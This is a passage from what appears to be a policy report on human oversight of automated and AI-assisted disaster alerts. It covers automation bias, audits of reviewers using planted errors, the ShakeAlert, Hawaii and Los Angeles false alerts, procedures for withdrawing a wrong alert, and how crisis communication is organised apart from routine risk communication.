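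The display should also list missing information. Participants in the trauma study questioned the collected information less than the recommendations, and one called the information "pretty objective". But a summary can mislead people by leaving something out, and the study's display did not show which findings were still to come.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first has mixed results. Earlier studies cited by Mastrianni and colleagues found that it makes people less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Hurried people also seem to stay with the first answer, which was the AI's prediction in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. When Cao and colleagues asked for people's own answers first, those with less time were less likely to change them. The method therefore helps when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI and does harm when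 the reviewer is less accurate. It also does not reliably prevent automation bias, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned 38 correct judgements they had already recorded. Its most dependable benefit is a record of what people would have decided alone, which an agency can get by using the method in a random tenth of cases.

The AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding uncertain answers reduces the harm from automation bias but increases false negatives, the cases that people wrongly clear. If an agency's handover rule sends cases to reviewers without the AI's label, the agency should check how many real events the reviewers miss in those cases.

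Planting known errors is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer is paying attention. A supervisor puts past mistakes, such as a destroyed house that the model marked as intact, among the day's labels and counts how many the reviewer corrects. Mastrianni and colleagues made a quarter of the recommendations in their study wrong because fewer errors would have told them little about over-reliance, while more could have made participants distrust the system. The share should be much lower in live work, and the software must remove every planted error before crews see the map. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so the agency should combine results over several months.

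Experiments with time limits suggest that people correct more of an AI's errors when they have longer for each case, which is a reason to limit caseload. The experiments do not give a safe number of cases per hour, but an agency can find one by planting errors at different workloads and noting where the catch rate drops. The rule for handing over cases then has to keep reviewers' workload within that limit. Explanations of the AI's output also take time. Forecasters in the 2022 experiment said that explanatory graphics helped them understand the guidance but added to their work.

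Rehearsing without the AI prepares staff for failures like those in Copenhagen. Staff could also practise unaided decisions continuously, as dispatchers did in the Swedish trial, where the system hid its advice in about half of the situations. This also gave the researchers an up-to-date baseline. An agency could hide the advice in one in ten routine cases, provided staff can safely make the decision alone.

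Staff should also learn a model's typical faults before they depend on it. Forecasters at Germany's national weather service compared its AI model with others almost daily before it went into operation, according to *AICON* (2026). They found it useful but noticed it tended to underpredict extremes. A forecaster who knows this can look more closely at a marginal storm warning. Research cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* found that teams perform better when people understand an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even if the AI itself does not improve.

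### Measuring what reviewers overturn

A high or low override rate does not show whether review works. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each overturn 105.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overturned | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 45 | 85 |
| Errors remaining | 100 | 85 | 165 |

Reviewer A removes 15 errors overall, while Reviewer B adds 65. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, review reduces harm only when more than half of the overturned outputs were wrong. To find out whether it does, the agency has to compare a sample of outputs, including some the reviewer left unchanged, with what happened.

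When the AI improves, a reviewer who used to reduce errors can start adding to them, even if their overturn rates stay the same. Suppose an update cuts the AI's errors from 100 to 20 per 1,000 outputs. If Reviewer A still overturns 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, A will correct 12 errors and introduce 49. The agency should therefore repeat the measurement after every major update.

That conclusion can reverse if some errors do more harm than others. If the 20 errors are damaged buildings marked as intact, and each of A's 49 mistakes only sends a crew to an intact building, the review is still worthwhile when missing a damaged building is more than about four times as harmful as a wasted visit. This threshold excludes the reviewer's time.

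### When the reviewer is weak

One objection to human review is that a reviewer who catches few errors adds delay without adding safety. The Swedish results partly support this. Leaving only the model's low-confidence cases to dispatchers would have scored 71.8%, about the same as always following the model (72.2%), so the dispatchers' judgement added no measurable benefit even in those cases. Both figures come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

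But the trial left out situations in which dispatchers knew something important that the model did not consider. Before asking for a comparison, dispatchers excluded cases where a patient's location affected the choice, or where someone was lying outdoors and might get dangerously cold. The trial therefore tested dispatchers where they had least to add. Their review also caused little delay. With the model's advice, they typically sent the ambulance 96 seconds after starting the comparison, compared with 202 seconds without it. Patients typically waited about half an hour, and removing the dispatcher could have saved them at most about a minute and a half.

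Counting individual overrides also misses faults that affect a whole batch. The CLARKE team withheld its results for Dekle Beach because the images were too coarse. A reviewer who is mediocre at grading single roofs can still recognize that kind of problem, and withholding one bad map may prevent more errors than months of checking labels.

If measurements show that a reviewer's overrides do more harm than good, the agency should first allow overrides only for stated reasons, such as a blurred photograph, a report from a crew or a fact missing from the model's inputs. If that doesn't help, it should stop requiring approval for reversible decisions and keep someone on duty who can halt the system. For an irreversible decision, such as demolishing a house, it should replace the quick check with a slower one that adds new evidence, such as an inspection on the ground.

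## Automatic alerts and how a wrong one is withdrawn

Some alerts leave no time for even a quick human review. An earthquake sends out weak P-waves at about 6 km per second and more damaging S-waves at about 3.5 km per second. Sensors near the epicentre pick up the P-waves, and an early warning system tries to alert people further away before the S-waves reach them. Each second spent checking the alert adds about 3.5 km to the radius within which it arrives too late.

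Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023 through an algorithm used in California. The algorithm issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the earthquake began. Allowing for delivery to phones, the alert would have been late within 15 to 20 km of the epicentre, and Gaziantep, a city of two million, would have had about five seconds' warning. If a duty officer had taken ten seconds to approve the alert, it would have been late within 50 to 55 km, about nine times the area, and would have reached Gaziantep after the S-waves. The officer would also have had little to check, with only a few seconds of data from the same handful of stations.

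People therefore have to control alerts before the earthquake, by choosing the conditions for sending one, and afterwards, by withdrawing any that were wrong. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates in California, Oregon and Washington, mostly uses conventional seismic algorithms instead of machine learning. But it poses the same problem as an automatic AI alert, because the software can send a wrong alert to people's phones before anyone has checked it.

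### How ShakeAlert decides to send an alert

The algorithm in the replay, EPIC, is one of three in ShakeAlert. A station triggers when the short-term average of its signal rises far enough above the long-term average. Once at least four triggers fit a single earthquake, EPIC calculates where it started and estimates its magnitude from up to four seconds of P-wave data. It revises both estimates as more data arrive. Four seconds is too short to capture the growth of a very large earthquake, so EPIC underestimates the magnitude of such earthquakes. A second algorithm, FinDer, treats the source as a line instead of a point, and a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved.

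USGS passes the result to partners, who deliver the alerts. The MyShake phone app warns people when the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5 and they can expect at least weak shaking (intensity 3 on the Modified Mercalli scale), according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*. Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the US system that messages phones in a chosen area without an app, require magnitude 5.0 and light shaking (intensity 4). The designers set the 4.5 threshold below the level at which damage is likely to allow for underestimates, much as Minson and colleagues recommend.

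Changes to the software go through a test platform. Its main rule is that a change should improve warning time or accuracy while adding as little complexity as possible (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026, *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*).

### The false alarm of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 that morning, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, but there had been no earthquake. ShakeAlert's automatic summary (2025) shows that the software used data from five stations and predicted moderate shaking in Carson City, light in Reno and weak in Sacramento. Alerts went out through WEA, MyShake and phone operating systems. Some reached the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, and USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later (Fang, 2025).

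Staff on watch around the clock checked the data and removed the false earthquake from the web, according to ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, quoted in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). USGS also posted on social media that the alerts were cancelled. One MyShake user, woken by the alert, looked again and found that the earthquake was no longer listed. The Berkeley team behind the app posted its own statement at 9:55, almost two hours after the alert, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. By then at least one television station had reported the earthquake. Neither news report mentions a follow-up message to the phones that had received the alert.

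USGS gave its preliminary explanation 40 days later, in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three of the five stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

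The four-station rule protects against false alarms only if stations fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in any given minute. Four stations would all trigger together in one minute out of a trillion. But if three of them share a communications link that fails just as often, a link failure and a false trigger at the fourth station are enough to cause a false alarm. That would happen in one minute out of a million, or about once every two years. Designers should therefore count independent sources of data as well as stations. The same problem affects a rule that sends an alert when three AI models agree, if all three use the same satellite feed.

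Requiring more stations would reduce false alarms but delay real alerts. When Marcou and colleagues replayed Türkiye's second large earthquake, which struck where stations were sparser, EPIC needed 10.4 seconds to collect four triggers. About 30% of the alerts to people who experienced severe shaking were late. Counting all stations on one link as a single source would avoid some of that delay, though not in districts where most stations share a link. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

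Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, had written to USGS on 10 December with four questions. They asked why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards check anomalous readings, how USGS was working with state and local officials, and what criteria govern public alerts. The January explanation answers the first question and part of the second. It does not address the other two, although local officials had to deal with a confused public.

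*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that preliminary findings pointed to a faulty power system at one Nevada station, which had disrupted data transmission. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert during the investigation. California's governor linked the false alarm to federal budget cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called the cause "purely technical". Nothing published so far shows that the cuts caused it. However, most of the false readings came from broken equipment, so maintenance funding affects the error rate. The proposed 2027 federal budget would cut ShakeAlert by $25.2 million. A House bill would preserve the funding, and Congress had not decided by late November 2026, according to KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026). USGS and the Nevada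 Seismological Laboratory are planning to extend public alerts to Nevada, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026).

### ShakeAlert's record

Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert estimated a magnitude of at least 4.5 for 95 events, of which 94 were real earthquakes (Lux, Smith and colleagues, *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, 2024). The false detection apparently never reached the public, since Lux told the New York Times that the December 2025 warning was the first sent by mistake. The system also failed to detect four earthquakes of that size at the edges of its network and placed three others more than 100 km from their true position, which its operators count as misses.

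MyShake said in December 2025 that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts. With one false alert, the false alarm ratio is about 0.6%, and the long-run figure could plausibly be as high as 3%. Both are far below the 75% for US tornado warnings, but the two systems define false alarms differently. ShakeAlert's figure counts an alert as correct if there was an earthquake, even if the person alerted did not feel it. In June 2026 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, set off alerts in Oakland and Berkeley because the threshold for delivery is weak shaking, although people there felt little (ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026)). KUNR's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026) describes phones more than 180 miles from the epicentre showing "Earthquake detected nearby", which many recipients would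 call a false alarm.

The count of correct alerts also includes late ones. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) uses public questionnaires from six California earthquakes. People reported many more late alerts, missed alerts and short warnings than expected from the times at which ShakeAlert published its messages. Saunders and Wald conclude that delivery delays are large and vary widely. An agency should therefore measure the time until the phone sounds, not the time until the software issues the alert.

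Marcou and colleagues suggest raising MyShake's threshold from weak to light shaking. In their replay of the larger Türkiye earthquake, both thresholds alerted practically everyone who experienced very strong shaking, while a threshold of moderate shaking would have missed 52% of the people at the lower end of that range. The light-shaking threshold would also have kept the December false alarm off MyShake users' phones in Sacramento and the Bay Area. However, it would have left more than 80% of the people who experienced moderate shaking in the replay without an alert. The study simulated one algorithm in two earthquakes, so it justifies a wider test but not yet a change to the threshold.

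### Google's warnings in Türkiye

Google's system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in Android phones. If a stationary phone registers a P-wave, it sends a signal with its rough location to a server, which compares signals from many phones and estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes two levels of alert, "BeAware" for light shaking and "TakeAction" for stronger shaking. TakeAction fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

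The magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, when only a TakeAction alert, the higher level, would have woken people. Google's system sent 469 TakeAction alerts and about half a million BeAware alerts, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Its magnitude estimate never rose above 4.9, which corresponds to less than one 20,000th of the energy released. For the second earthquake that day, it sent 8,158 TakeAction alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. Google's researchers later ran a revised algorithm on the first earthquake, and it generated 10 million TakeAction alerts and 67 million BeAware alerts.

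The rerun shows that the phones had recorded enough to support a much better warning. It does not show how the system will perform in future earthquakes, because the researchers revised the algorithm knowing what had gone wrong in this one. The magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Türkiye in April 2025 is fairer evidence. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system alerted more than 16 million users, with 99% precision. But an earthquake of that size does not test whether the system would still underestimate a very large one, as it did in 2023.

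False alarms also tend to come to light sooner than missed events. Everyone who received the Nevada alert soon knew that nothing had happened. In Türkiye, people who got no alert had little reason to report it, and Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". The detailed account came out more than two years after the earthquake. ShakeAlert's practice is better because it generates a summary for every event with an estimated magnitude of 3.5 or more and has people review its messages for those of 4.0 or more.

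In October 2026 Google expanded its earthquake alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 (Kerns (2026), in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*). Some countries, such as Venezuela, have no national system. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that governments may decide they do not need to build one. Even a government content to rely on Google needs a contact at the company who can withdraw an alert, because government officials cannot do so themselves.

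### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording that began and ended with "exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal reported believing the threat was real. Colleagues in the room knew it was a drill, but the agency did not require anyone else to approve an alert before it was sent. The software also showed the same confirmation question for tests and live alerts.

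Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave the Federal Communications Commission a timeline that shows where the 38 minutes went.

| Time | What the agency did | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:09 | Realised the mistake and told the governor | 2 |
| 8:09–8:12 | Informed the military and police, then cancelled retransmission | 3 |
| 8:12–8:27 | Called counties and broadcasters, and posted on social media at 8:20 | 15 |
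| 8:27–8:31 | Met to choose a type of message and checked the choice with the federal agency FEMA | 4 |
| 8:31–8:45 | Wrote and sent the correction to phones, television and radio | 14 |

Staff spent almost none of this time finding out whether a missile was coming. The cancellation at 8:12 only stopped equipment from repeating the alert. It did not remove the message from phones or notify anyone that they were safe. Staff then spent 15 minutes using slower channels before they discussed sending a correction through the one that had carried the alert. They reached FEMA on the second attempt and agreed on the message type in 45 seconds. The governor could not repost the agency's correction until 8:24 because he had forgotten his Twitter password.

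Hawaii afterwards required two officers to validate every alert and prepared a correction template. A second officer would probably have stopped this alert, since the other officers had heard the word "exercise". The template could have saved most of the last 14 minutes.

### The Los Angeles evacuation warning

On 9 January 2025, during several large wildfires, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire to nearly 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the error to Genasys software that failed to upload the map of the target area to the federal alert channel and did not warn staff that the map was missing. Without the map, the alert went to the whole county. The message did not clearly state which area it covered, so people far from the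 fire could not tell that it was not meant for them.

The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. This was faster than in Hawaii, but the correction was harder to write. Hawaii could tell everyone that there was no danger, whereas in Los Angeles, people near the Kenneth Fire still had to prepare to leave and other fires were burning elsewhere. Simply telling everyone to disregard the warning could have put some of them in danger.

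Phones kept receiving old alerts for days, even when none were active. Los Angeles County (2025) relayed an initial explanation that mobile phone equipment had stored messages and released them when the power came back. Garcia's office instead blames overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. In either case, a cancellation may not reach every device, so each alert needs a date and time in its text. The county has since added these to its templates.

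Genasys suspected a network disruption but could not reproduce the error. It added a prompt to notify staff when an alert will go to the whole county. This is better than silently widening the area or blocking the alert, since blocking it would leave people near the fire without a warning. The county had the state send its alerts from 10 January and returned to Genasys on 30 January, after the company tested the new safeguards. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* found that the county's independent after-action review left out the mistaken alert, even though Garcia's report had suggested that the reviewers look into the company's explanation.

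### A withdrawal procedure

These cases suggest treating withdrawal as two steps, since stopping an alert requires less evidence than telling the public they are safe. The time limits below are targets based on the cases. None of the three agencies is known to have met the second limit, so an agency should test it in drills before relying on it.

| | Stop the alert | Correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any duty officer trained on the alert system | The duty officer and one colleague |
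| Evidence | Good reason to think that the alert was unintended, went to the wrong area or used faulty data | Confirmation from a source that did not contribute to the alert |
| Channels | The alert system and every partner that repeats its messages | Every channel that carried the alert, then broadcasters, emergency call centres, social media and the website |
| Time after the alert | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

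The duty officer should be able to stop a wrong alert without permission from a director or an elected official, who may be asleep or locked out of an account. If the alert was correct for some people, as in Los Angeles, stopping it also prevents it from reaching anyone in danger who has not yet received it. The officer should then immediately resend the warning to the right area.

As with the cost-loss rule, how sure the officer needs to be before correcting an alert depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly telling people they are safe from a fast-moving fire would do 99 times as much harm as leaving a false alert in place, the officer should be at least 99% sure the alert was wrong. Staff can correct an earthquake alert quickly because the danger soon passes. S-waves cover 300 km in about 86 seconds, so after two minutes a mistaken correction would expose hardly anyone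 to the shaking the alert predicted. By then, stations near the reported epicentre will also have recorded strong shaking or none, so staff can check them before correcting the alert. Near a coast, they should also rule out a tsunami before telling anyone it is safe to return.

If staff cannot confirm the error within ten minutes, they should announce that they are checking the alert and tell people to keep following it until they hear more. Without that announcement, people have to guess from social media.

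The correction should go to the same phones as the alert, because people who missed the television news may still be sheltering or driving away. If people are likely to be acting on the alert, the correction should be just as loud. For an earthquake that never came, an ordinary app notification is enough. Where one organisation detects the hazard and another runs the app, the plan has to name who sends the correction on each channel. Otherwise the detecting organisation may delete its web page while the app operator takes two hours to post a statement.

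A correction has to identify the wrong alert, say who is still in danger, tell each group what to do, and give the time and the issuing authority. An invented version for Los Angeles would fit within the 360-character limit for WEA messages:

> Correction from LA County, Jan 9, 4:06 PM. The evacuation warning sent at 3:56 PM was for the Kenneth Fire area only: [zone names]. If you are there, be ready to leave now. If you are elsewhere, it does not apply to you. Warnings for other fires still apply. Map: [link]

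Some WEA messages are limited to 90 characters, so the template also needs a short version: "Only people near the Kenneth Fire need to act on the 3:56 PM evacuation warning." Neither version includes the cause of the error, because staff rarely know it at that point and people can act without it.

Once the correction is out, the system's owner has to decide whether automatic alerts stay on. Switching off a whole earthquake warning system after one false alarm could leave millions of people unwarned, so disconnecting only the faulty part is usually better, as ShakeAlert's operators did with some Nevada stations. If nobody can find the faulty part, a backup run by another agency is safer, provided both sides have agreed on and practised the arrangement beforehand. After a false alarm or a missed event, the owner should also set a date for publishing preliminary findings. Staff should rehearse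 the whole procedure on a test system that cannot reach the public, since Hawaii's false alert began as a drill.

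## Organising crisis communication apart from routine risk communication

An agency needs separate rules for routine and crisis communication, and a rule for switching between them. For most of the year, its communication staff run campaigns and public meetings, where a week's delay does little harm, but in a flood they have to issue instructions within minutes. Hawaii's false missile alert stayed uncorrected for 38 minutes partly because nobody had prepared a correction, and the same lack of preparation can delay a correct warning.

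### How the two kinds of communication differ

Risk communication is a continuing exchange with the public and stakeholders about hazards that may occur. Crisis communication is the urgent information and instructions that officials issue during an event, under a command structure. The table compares the two for a town on a river.

| | Risk communication | Crisis communication |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people understand the flood risk, prepare for it and influence the town's plans | Get people to take a particular action in time |
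| Audience | Everyone with an interest, including people whose homes will never flood | People in danger now, then those who may be next |
| Timing | Months or years | Minutes or hours |
| Direction | Both ways, and objections can change the plan | Mostly outwards, with reports from the public coming back |
| Approval | A department head, after consultation | The incident commander or a named deputy, within minutes |
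| Uncertainty | Staff can explain ranges and disagreements, and wait for better evidence | Staff state the uncertainty and give an instruction anyway |

The last row causes the most trouble. At a public meeting, an engineer can explain that two models disagree about whether the flood wall would hold. If, at two in the morning, there is a 40% chance that the wall will fail, people still need to hear both the uncertainty and what to do: "The wall may fail tonight. Leave now." Staff used to public meetings may wait until they are sure before giving that warning, while staff used to emergencies may present the failure as certain.

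### Routine consultation under ISO 31000

Many organisations manage risk according to ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected by it. This broad definition would cover the people of Carnation, below Seattle's dam. ISO also asks organisations to involve stakeholders early enough to take account of their knowledge and views, and to be explicit about the limits of the information they use.

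In the standard, as summarised in The Art of Service's *ISO 31000:2018 5.4.5*, communication shares information with its intended audience, while consultation also gathers feedback that participants expect to shape decisions. A leaflet about a new AI flood model is therefore only communication unless residents can still change something, such as the alert threshold, the languages of the warnings or the number of unnecessary evacuations the town will accept.

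Agencies cannot consult residents about acceptable errors during a flood, so crisis staff need the results of that consultation in advance, as thresholds and message templates. An agency that reviews its error margin every March could consult residents in the autumn and publish what it changed in response. If residents ask for fewer false alarms and the agency keeps its threshold, it should explain which floods it might otherwise miss.

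### Crisis communication under incident command

In the United States, emergency services work under the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a common set of structures for managing anything from a traffic accident to a hurricane. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Basic Guidance for Public Information Officers* (2020) describes how communication works within it. A public information officer (PIO) gathers and verifies information, drafts messages, briefs the media and monitors rumours. When several agencies send PIOs, the incident commander names one as the lead. The commander approves what the agencies release about the incident, in collaboration with the lead PIO.

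The agencies coordinate through a joint information system of shared procedures and tools. They may also set up a joint information centre, where their PIOs work together in person or online. FEMA's principle for the centre is "Many voices, one message". Each agency keeps control of information about its own programmes. A water company, for example, decides what to say about its pipes but agrees the wording and timing with the others.

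FEMA wants approval to be quick enough that accurate information still goes out on time, but it sets no limit in minutes. Requiring more approvers makes delay more likely. Suppose four agencies must each approve a message, and each independently answers within five minutes 80% of the time. All four will answer within five minutes only 41% of the time. If either the commander or a deputy can approve the message alone, and the same assumptions hold, at least one will answer within five minutes 96% of the time. The other agencies can comment, but the message should not wait for them.

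The joint centre should also not interfere with the first alert. The alerting authority sends it under its own rules, and the PIO's job is to repeat and explain it. FEMA advises those responsible to take all necessary steps to alert the public when lives depend on speed.

### What the other ISO standards add

ISO 22361, *Security and resilience* (2022), gives guidelines on crisis management for organisations of any kind. It defines crisis communication as information, updates and instructions for people inside and outside the organisation. Agencies easily forget the people inside. If call-takers learn of an evacuation order from a caller, they cannot answer the caller's questions, so the plan should require agencies to send each message to the emergency call centre no later than to the public.

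ISO 22361 distinguishes incidents, which established plans can often resolve, from crises, which are typically rare and demand a more flexible response. By that definition, a familiar river flood might never count as a crisis, even though people have to leave their homes. A disaster agency should therefore activate crisis communication whenever the public may need urgent instructions, whatever the event is called. The standard also notes that good crisis communication can protect an organisation's reputation and brand. That is a reasonable aim for a company recalling a product, but an official worried about the agency's reputation may be slow to admit that an alert was wrong.

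Public warning has its own standard, ISO 22322, which is also part of the *Security and resilience* (2022) series. It divides the work into monitoring the hazard and disseminating the warning. It also divides the warning into an alert, such as a siren, which gets people's attention, and a notification, which tells them what is happening and what to do. The standard does not cover the earlier assessment of hazards, so an agency also needs something like ISO 31000.

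ISO 22329 (2021) covers the use of social media in emergencies, both to inform people and to gather reports from them. FEMA's guidance overlaps with this standard but is more useful for daily work because it lists tasks and how often to do them.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila and a late alert in Valencia

In early 2009, months of small earthquakes worried the people of L'Aquila in central Italy, and a local technician predicted a large one. Italy's Civil Protection Department called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting in the city on 31 March. The department's head had described the meeting in a phone call as a media operation to calm the public. In a television interview recorded before the experts met, the deputy head said the tremors were discharging energy and that the situation was favourable. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people.

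The statement about energy was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 4.1, about the size of the largest tremor before the meeting, releases roughly 1/2,000 of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, so small tremors do not use up the energy of a large one. If anything, a swarm slightly raises the chance of a larger earthquake, although that chance usually remains low.

Relatives testified that some of the victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor, but stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance. A court convicted the deputy head and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld the deputy head's conviction for some of the deaths, with a shorter sentence. Because the testimony came from bereaved families after the event, it cannot establish how many people died because of the reassurance, but it is strong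 evidence that people may abandon a sensible habit when an official tells them there is no danger.

The department had turned a scientific consultation into a public message, and its spokesman announced the conclusion before the consultation took place. The department could have accurately said that nobody could predict an earthquake, that a large one was unlikely but possible, and that anyone in an old building who usually went outside after a strong tremor should keep doing so.

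In Valencia, the main failure was delay. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of the province before 8 a.m. Around midday, the regional president said the storm should weaken by about 6 p.m. The regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m., and the alert to mobile phones went out at 8:11 p.m., more than twelve hours after the red warning. By then, several towns were under water. More than 220 people died in the province.

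The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs, although many of the victims died on ground floors and in garages. An earlier alert would have given people time to act, but nobody can say how many would have acted. Officials already had a severe warning that morning, so a better forecast would have made little difference. They needed a flood message written in advance and a rule requiring them to meet.

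### The switch, step by step

FEMA leaves it to the public information officer and the commander to judge when they need a joint information centre. In light of the Valencia floods, it is safer to write down the conditions beforehand. The steps below are for a district with a flood plan, and the times given are suggestions to test in exercises.

1. **Activate the crisis structure.** The duty officer activates it when the weather service issues its highest warning, when the flood model reaches a set probability, or when any alert goes to the public. Anyone on the duty list can also activate it on their own judgement. This threshold should be much lower than the one for warning the public. If assembling the team costs $4,000 and starting late would cost $400,000 in avoidable losses, the cost-loss rule says to assemble it at a 1% chance. Most activations will then end without a flood, and residents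 need not notice them.

2. **Name who speaks.** The commander names the lead PIO and one main spokesperson within 15 minutes. Scientists can explain the hazard, but only the spokesperson or the alerting authority gives instructions. Elected officials may repeat the current message, but they should not make their own forecasts. Nobody tells the public that the danger has passed until the commander has approved the statement and a specialist has confirmed the evidence for it.

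3. **Use messages approved beforehand.** FEMA recommends that PIOs keep pre-scripted messages ready. Each should cover one action, such as going upstairs, leaving an area or boiling water, with blanks for the place and time. The commander approves the wording before the season, so that on the night the duty officer has to check only the blanks. The PIO also lists what staff may release without approval, such as road closures that the police have already announced.

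4. **Set a rhythm for updates.** FEMA suggests posting several times a day during a response, as close to real time as possible. In a fast flood, an update every hour is more useful, and each should give the time of the next. The team publishes on time even when nothing has changed, because otherwise people cannot tell whether silence means safety or a broken system.

5. **Pause the routine channels.** FEMA advises planning social media content weeks ahead, so a cheerful post about sandbag day could go out during the flood. The duty officer stops all scheduled posts, and the PIO postpones public meetings. The agency's website carries the current instruction at the top, and its social media accounts repeat it. FEMA tells PIOs not to post anything on social media that is missing from a government site, which also gives people a place to check whether a message is real.

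6. **Return to normal in stages.** The commander decides when to close the joint information centre, after consulting the lead PIO and the section chiefs. Before it closes, staff announce who will answer questions from now on, and give the agencies taking over a casebook, or record of the work so far. Messages about repairs, health risks, fraud and aid continue until recovery is complete. The agency restarts ordinary campaigns when no instruction is in force and people are no longer searching for relatives.

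The team then reviews what went wrong and feeds the findings back into routine consultation. Residents who evacuated unnecessarily are likely to have views on the evacuation threshold.

### The case against strict separation

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches a model called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication, which treats routine risk communication and crisis communication as parts of one process. In its original form, the process has five stages: pre-crisis, initial event, maintenance, resolution and evaluation, which prepares for the next crisis. Supporters of the model can point out that residents keep their memories when a commander takes over, so people who distrusted the agency months earlier will probably distrust its evacuation order.

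FEMA partly agrees. It assigns preparedness campaigns and crisis messages to the same public information officers, and uses the CDC model's name for its advice to express empathy, promote action and show respect. It also warns that a social media account that does not engage with people between emergencies will have less effect during one. An agency that created a separate account for disasters would have to attract followers while a disaster was under way.

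The argument that routine work makes people follow warnings is stronger than the direct evidence for it. In the interview study *Health risk communication and infodemic management in Iran*, four respondents suggested that a lack of community-centred work had made risk communication less effective in most provinces during the COVID-19 pandemic, and eight stressed the importance of involving communities. These are the opinions of people with experience of such work, and the study did not compare how well different communities followed advice. The L'Aquila case also shows that trust can do harm, because people would have been more likely to go outside if they had distrusted the official.

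The objection is convincing about people and relationships, but much less so about authority. The same staff can run routine meetings and the crisis information centre, using the same accounts and neighbourhood contacts. But the rules have to change on who approves a message, how long approval may take and whether the audience can still alter the decision. If those rules stay the same in a crisis, the agency will either consult for too long or, as in L'Aquila, present a reassurance as the result of a consultation.

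### Where AI fits in each structure

ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, distinguishes communicating with people in times of safety from communicating in times of risk. One of its examples, a UNESCO chatbot for eastern Africa, does both. Before a disaster, the chatbot passes on weather forecasts and collects reports of damage to the landscape. During one, it gathers texts and photographs with their locations, and afterwards it directs people to shelters and food. An agency using the same software throughout would have to change the rules for what the chatbot may tell people as soon as the crisis structure starts.

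The ITU report has a useful list of applications but is a poor guide to how well current AI performs. Much of its text had already appeared in ITU's *AI for communications* (2023), and its literature search covers 2018 to 2021. It calls accurate machine translation "a challenging task", a judgement that predates today's language models. Its discussion of translation and chatbots gives no error rates.

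For *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* (Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) Regional Office for Europe and the University of Zurich surveyed 54 researchers and communication professionals from 27 countries in mid-2024. In a second round, 34 of them chose the three most important items from each list of findings. The study concerns health emergencies, but the tasks are much the same in disaster management.

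| Item | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Opportunity: generating and distributing content | 44% |
| Opportunity: monitoring public conversation | 32% |
| Opportunity: communicating in several languages | 15% |
| Risk: algorithmic bias | 32% |
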